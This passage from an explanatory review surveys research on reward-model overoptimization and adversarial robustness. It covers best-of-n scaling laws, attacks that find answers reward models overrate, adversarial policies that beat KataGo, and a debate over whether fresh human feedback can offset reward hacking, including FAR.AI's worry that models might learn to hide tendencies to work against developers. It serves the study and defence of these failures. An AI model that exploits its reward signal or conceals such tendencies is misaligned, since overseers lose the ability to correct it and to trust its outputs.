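where α and β are constants fitted separately for each method. Gao and colleagues chose the first formula after seeing results for n up to 1,000, and it then correctly predicted the results for n up to 60,000.

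Suppose α = 1 and β = 0.2 for best-of-n. V then peaks at 1.25 above its starting level when d = 2.5, which takes about 1,400 samples. It returns to its starting level when d = 5, which would take about 200 billion samples. Halving β to 0.1 would double both the height of the peak and the distance at which it occurs.

Larger reward models had smaller values of β, which Gao and colleagues interpret as a gradual improvement in robustness. According to these formulas, this improvement delays the fall in V but never prevents it. More training data also helped, but reward models with fewer than about 2,000 comparisons did little better than chance. A KL penalty had the same effect on V as stopping earlier. The size of the language model mattered little. V peaked at almost the same divergence for a model with 6 billion parameters as for one with 1.2 billion, the only two sizes they tried.

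Gao and colleagues attribute part of the gap between U and V to the regressional effect. They attribute the eventual fall in V mainly to the extremal effect, because optimisation moves answers away from those the reward model was trained on. They think their models were too weak to cause adversarial effects. Kwa and colleagues suspect that the reward model's errors depended on true value. Both explanations could be right, since if a reward model greatly overrates strange, bad answers, its errors are largest on unfamiliar answers and also depend on true value.

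We can't tell these explanations apart from the curves alone, because independent heavy-tailed errors produced a similar rise and fall in an earlier example. But the experiment rules out causal effects in Manheim and Garrabrant's sense, because each text's gold score is fixed and optimisation only selects among texts.

A gold model also leaves out some errors that a real judge would make. It always makes the same choice between two answers, whereas people can be inconsistent. It reads the same text as the smaller models, so it has no extra information about the world. It also can't reveal cases where people approve of something they don't want, like the robot hand that only appears to hold a ball. Gao and colleagues acknowledge this last limitation and warn that scores from different reward models may be correlated. If the gold model and a smaller model overrate the same answer, the experiment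 counts their shared error as true value.

### Training reward models on their mistakes

In *Adversarial Training of Reward Models*, Bukharin, Qian and colleagues (2025) tried to make reward models more robust by finding answers they overrate. They trained a language model to write answers that one reward model rated highly and a second rated poorly. Among these answers, greater disagreement between the reward models usually meant lower quality (a correlation of −0.70), but among ordinary answers there was almost no relationship (−0.05). Disagreement can therefore help find strange failures, but it is a poor guide to everyday errors.

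The attack worked on three leading reward models. People who compared the attacking answers with ordinary ones found that the reward models had ranked 79% to 100% of the pairs wrongly. Each model had different weaknesses, and attacks on one worked poorly or not at all on the others.

In each round of defence, Bukharin and colleagues added about 1,000 pairs to the training data and trained a new reward model from scratch. Each pair ranked an ordinary answer above an attacking one, so nobody had to label the pairs by hand. After two rounds, the attack procedure no longer worked. Adding many more pairs gave worse results, perhaps because the attacking answers were too similar to one another.

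Developers could then train a language model against the hardened reward model for about three times as many steps without visible reward hacking, or two to three times as many in tests with real human preference data. But the language model's best quality during training improved only slightly, and the hardened reward model scored 84.0% on a standard test, up from 83.3%. The extra pairs seem mainly to have corrected errors that matter late in training, which are probably extremal. They did much less to improve the ranking of ordinary good answers, so the regressional effect probably changed little. The procedure used three times as much computation as ordinary training.

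A reward model can fail completely against a determined attacker even though ordinary training rarely finds its worst errors, so how robust it appears depends heavily on how its errors are searched for. Bukharin and colleagues trained one language model against an unhardened reward model for three times the optimal duration. On test questions, only about 1% of its answers were rated above average by the reward model but among the worst by the gold model. The attacking model, with four tries at each question, produced such an answer for every question.

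The claim of no visible reward hacking depends on the judges. In the tests with human preference data, Bukharin and colleagues used three other models as judges. People found that one of them, the reward model Llama-Nemotron 70B, had misranked 83% of the pairs in an attack designed for it. Another, Llama 405B, judged only 24% of those attacks successful. That figure may be low partly because the researchers counted a verdict only if the judge gave it with the answers in both orders. So the judges could have missed some reward hacking, but they probably caught much of it, since the training did not optimise answers against them and attacks rarely transferred between models.

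### Does resistance to one attack carry over?

Tamber, Oyarhoseini and Lin (2026), in *Unifying Adversarial Robustness and Training Across Text Scoring Models*, found that training against one attack often does not protect against others. For example, training a model to resist small edits did not reliably stop it from giving a higher score to an answer with an irrelevant sentence inserted. They therefore combined several kinds of training.

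Much of this training penalised the reward model when an altered answer scored higher than the original, but not when it scored lower. This avoids one problem with small-change robustness, because the model can still lower an answer's score when an edit deletes a crucial "not". It can still cause underrating, for instance when an edit corrects a mistake. Training the model to give paraphrases equal scores, which penalises changes in both directions, helped less.

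The table shows how often attacks succeeded against a reward model before and after medium-strength combined training. In the first three rows, an attack succeeds if it raises a worse answer's score above a better one's. In the last row, it succeeds if the inserted sentence raises the score at all.

| Attack | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Simple changes to letters and words | 93.3% | 62.7% |
| Edits chosen using the reward model's parameters | 95.3% | 64.7% |
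| Plausible word substitutions | 99.3% | 97.0% |
| Irrelevant inserted sentences | 2.33% | 0.03% |

Each editing attack could take up to 512 steps and try 256 versions at each step, or about 130,000 in all. Tamber and colleagues warn that lower limits make models look more robust than they are. Even where success rates barely fell, attacks took more steps. Plausible word substitutions took an average of 83 steps after training, up from 49.

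They then trained language models against the original and hardened reward models, and used another language model, Gemini 3 Flash, to compare their answers. The next table shows how often it chose each side's answer. The remaining comparisons were ties.

| Strength of hardening | KL penalty | Preferred hardened | Preferred original |
|---|---|---|---|
| Medium | 0.01 | 46.3% | 42.6% |
| Medium | 0.02 | 46.1% | 39.9% |
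| High | 0.01 | 46.5% | 42.5% |
| High | 0.02 | 45.8% | 38.9% |

All four differences are statistically significant but small. Tamber and colleagues found no significant difference between medium and high hardening. KL divergence per token tended to be highest with the original reward model, lower with medium hardening and lowest with high hardening.

They regard better answers with less divergence as a sign of reduced reward hacking. Lower divergence alone would be weak evidence, because stopping training early also lowers it. However, the language model trained on the original reward model did better with the weaker penalty, beating the untrained model in 55.5% of comparisons, against 52.5% with the stronger one. It had therefore probably not passed its peak, so drifting less would not have improved it. But this also means the experiment provides little evidence about what happens after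 the peak.

Better accuracy on ordinary answers does not seem to explain the improvement either. The strongly hardened reward model did worse than the original on ordinary held-out data, yet it produced a better language model. This suggests that hardening reduced extremal errors rather than everyday noise, although the experiment did not separate the two. The judge was also a model, Gemini, so any preferences it shares with the hardened reward models would count in their favour.

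### Do repeated defences converge?

If each round of attack and defence removed some of a judge's errors, enough rounds might remove nearly all of them. The board game Go is a good test of this because its rules determine who wins, so researchers don't need a model to stand in for true value.

A Go program chooses moves by searching ahead and estimating who is winning. *Adversarial Policies Beat Superhuman Go AIs* (2022) describes opponents that beat KataGo, the strongest open-source Go program, but lose to amateurs. The best opponent won by capturing a ring-shaped group of stones that KataGo failed to protect.

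KataGo's developer began adding such positions to its training in December 2022. For *Can Go AIs Be Adversarially Robust?* (2024), Tseng, McLean and colleagues then trained new attackers against the improved program. They also tried nine rounds of attack and defence, and a program with a different kind of neural network. The table shows how often new attackers won. Search visits measure how much the defender looks ahead before each move. Tseng and colleagues estimate that 64 visits are enough for superhuman play.

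| Defence | Defender's search visits | Attacker's win rate |
|---|---|---|
| None (2022 network) | 4,096 | 97% |
| Training on known attacks, December 2023 | 4,096 | 65% |
| Training on known attacks, May 2024 | 65,536 | 56% |
| Nine rounds of attack and defence | 65,536 | 42% |
| Different kind of network | 65,536 | 78% |

More search often helped. *Beyond the Board*, FAR.AI's summary of this work, notes that the December 2023 network lost only 27% of games to the same attacker when the network used 65,536 visits. The developer then added positions from that attacker to KataGo's training, but another new attacker still beat the May 2024 network in most games.

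In the nine-round experiment, each defender quickly learned to beat the latest attacker in more than 95% of games. New attackers then found slightly different ring-shaped groups that the defender misjudged. People find the variants about equally easy to handle. In a discussion of *Beyond the Board*, KataGo's developer stressed that even attacks that looked different used ring-shaped groups.

Hardening did raise the compute needed for attacks. One new attacker, which had not trained against any earlier defenders, took less than 5% of the final defender's training compute to train. It won 81% of games against the final defender at 512 visits, but only 4% at 4,096.

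A failed attack does not prove that the defender is robust. In three of the nine rounds, the new attacker did relatively poorly. But the ninth attacker, which was trained for longer, beat all of the defenders, including the three that had seemed more robust. Tseng and colleagues conclude that the earlier attackers had got stuck. The attack on reward models that stopped working after two rounds may also have got stuck, and a longer search or a different starting point might have succeeded.

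The Go experiments isolate the adversarial effect better than the other experiments because the attacker's goal is exactly opposed to the defender's and both can see the whole board. They provide little evidence about regressional effects, since the attacker deliberately steers play towards errors instead of selecting lucky scores. They also don't test what happens when people's approval differs from what they want.

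Tseng and colleagues think training against enough varied attacks might still produce a fully robust Go program. Their main obstacle was the computing needed to find attacks, which was 18 times as much as they needed to defend against them.

### Could fresh feedback replace robustness?

Critics of *AI Safety in a World of Vulnerable Machine Learning Systems* think that human corrections during training make a perfectly robust reward model unnecessary. They argue that the reward model only has to be right about the answers the language model currently gives, because people will see any exploit in the next batch of answers and rate it poorly. On this view, training can still work with a less robust reward model, but it needs more human ratings.

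The critics add that the number of ratings needed seems manageable today and appears to fall as models get larger. A KL penalty also limits how far a language model can move between updates. The critics accept that the raters must not be fooled.

The formula from Gao and colleagues for reinforcement learning gives this view some support. With α = 1 and β = 0.5, V peaks at about 1.36 above its starting level when d is about 2.72. If developers retrain the reward model at that point and the constants stay the same, the next stage adds another 1.36. If distances also add up across stages, four stages would give a total gain of about 5.4. Gao and colleagues did not test this, and they expect the formula to stop holding when stages become too short.

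FAR.AI accepts much of the critics' argument in its reply. If people can recognise the exploits, the worst likely result is a language model that moves from one exploit to the next and never becomes useful. But correcting the exploits could take an enormous number of ratings if the reward model doesn't generalise from them. Suppose exploits are combinations of 20 features. A reward model that learns to ignore each feature separately might need about 20 corrections, while one that has to be corrected on every combination would need about a million. At that point, developers might as well drop the reward model and have people score the answers directly.

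The experiments offer some support to both sides. Two rounds of about 1,000 pairs were enough to stop one attack on reward models, which suggests that corrections can require little data. However, KataGo still misjudged new ring-shaped groups after training on many others, which supports FAR.AI's doubts about generalisation. But the Go defenders usually beat the attackers they had already met, and defending took far fewer resources than attacking. Frequent updates might therefore be enough if the language model changes little between them. Tseng and colleagues similarly suggest that defenders could learn while an attack is under way.

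FAR.AI also expects feedback to become harder to supply. Today's training may mostly draw out skills that a language model already has, but teaching it new skills could take many more steps. People might not be able to rate answers quickly enough, and for some tasks they might not be able to judge the answers at all. For those tasks, the judge could flag when it is unsure and pass the question to a more elaborate form of oversight. This may be easier than judging every answer correctly, but the judge would still have to recognise the answers that could fool it.

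The two sides also disagree about the effects of briefly rewarding an exploit. FAR.AI worries that this could strengthen a model's tendency to work against its developers, and that later corrections might teach the model to hide the tendency instead of removing it. The critics see little reason to expect this from occasional exploits. None of the experiments above tested whether it happens.

FAR.AI has proposed a way to avoid the risk. After people rate the latest answers, developers would return the language model to its state before that stage of training, then repeat the stage with the corrected reward model. They could do this until people approved of the result, so the version they kept would not have been rewarded for the exploits people had found. This would probably require many more human ratings than ordinary training, and the number of extra ratings would roughly measure how much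 more human work is needed because the reward model isn't robust.
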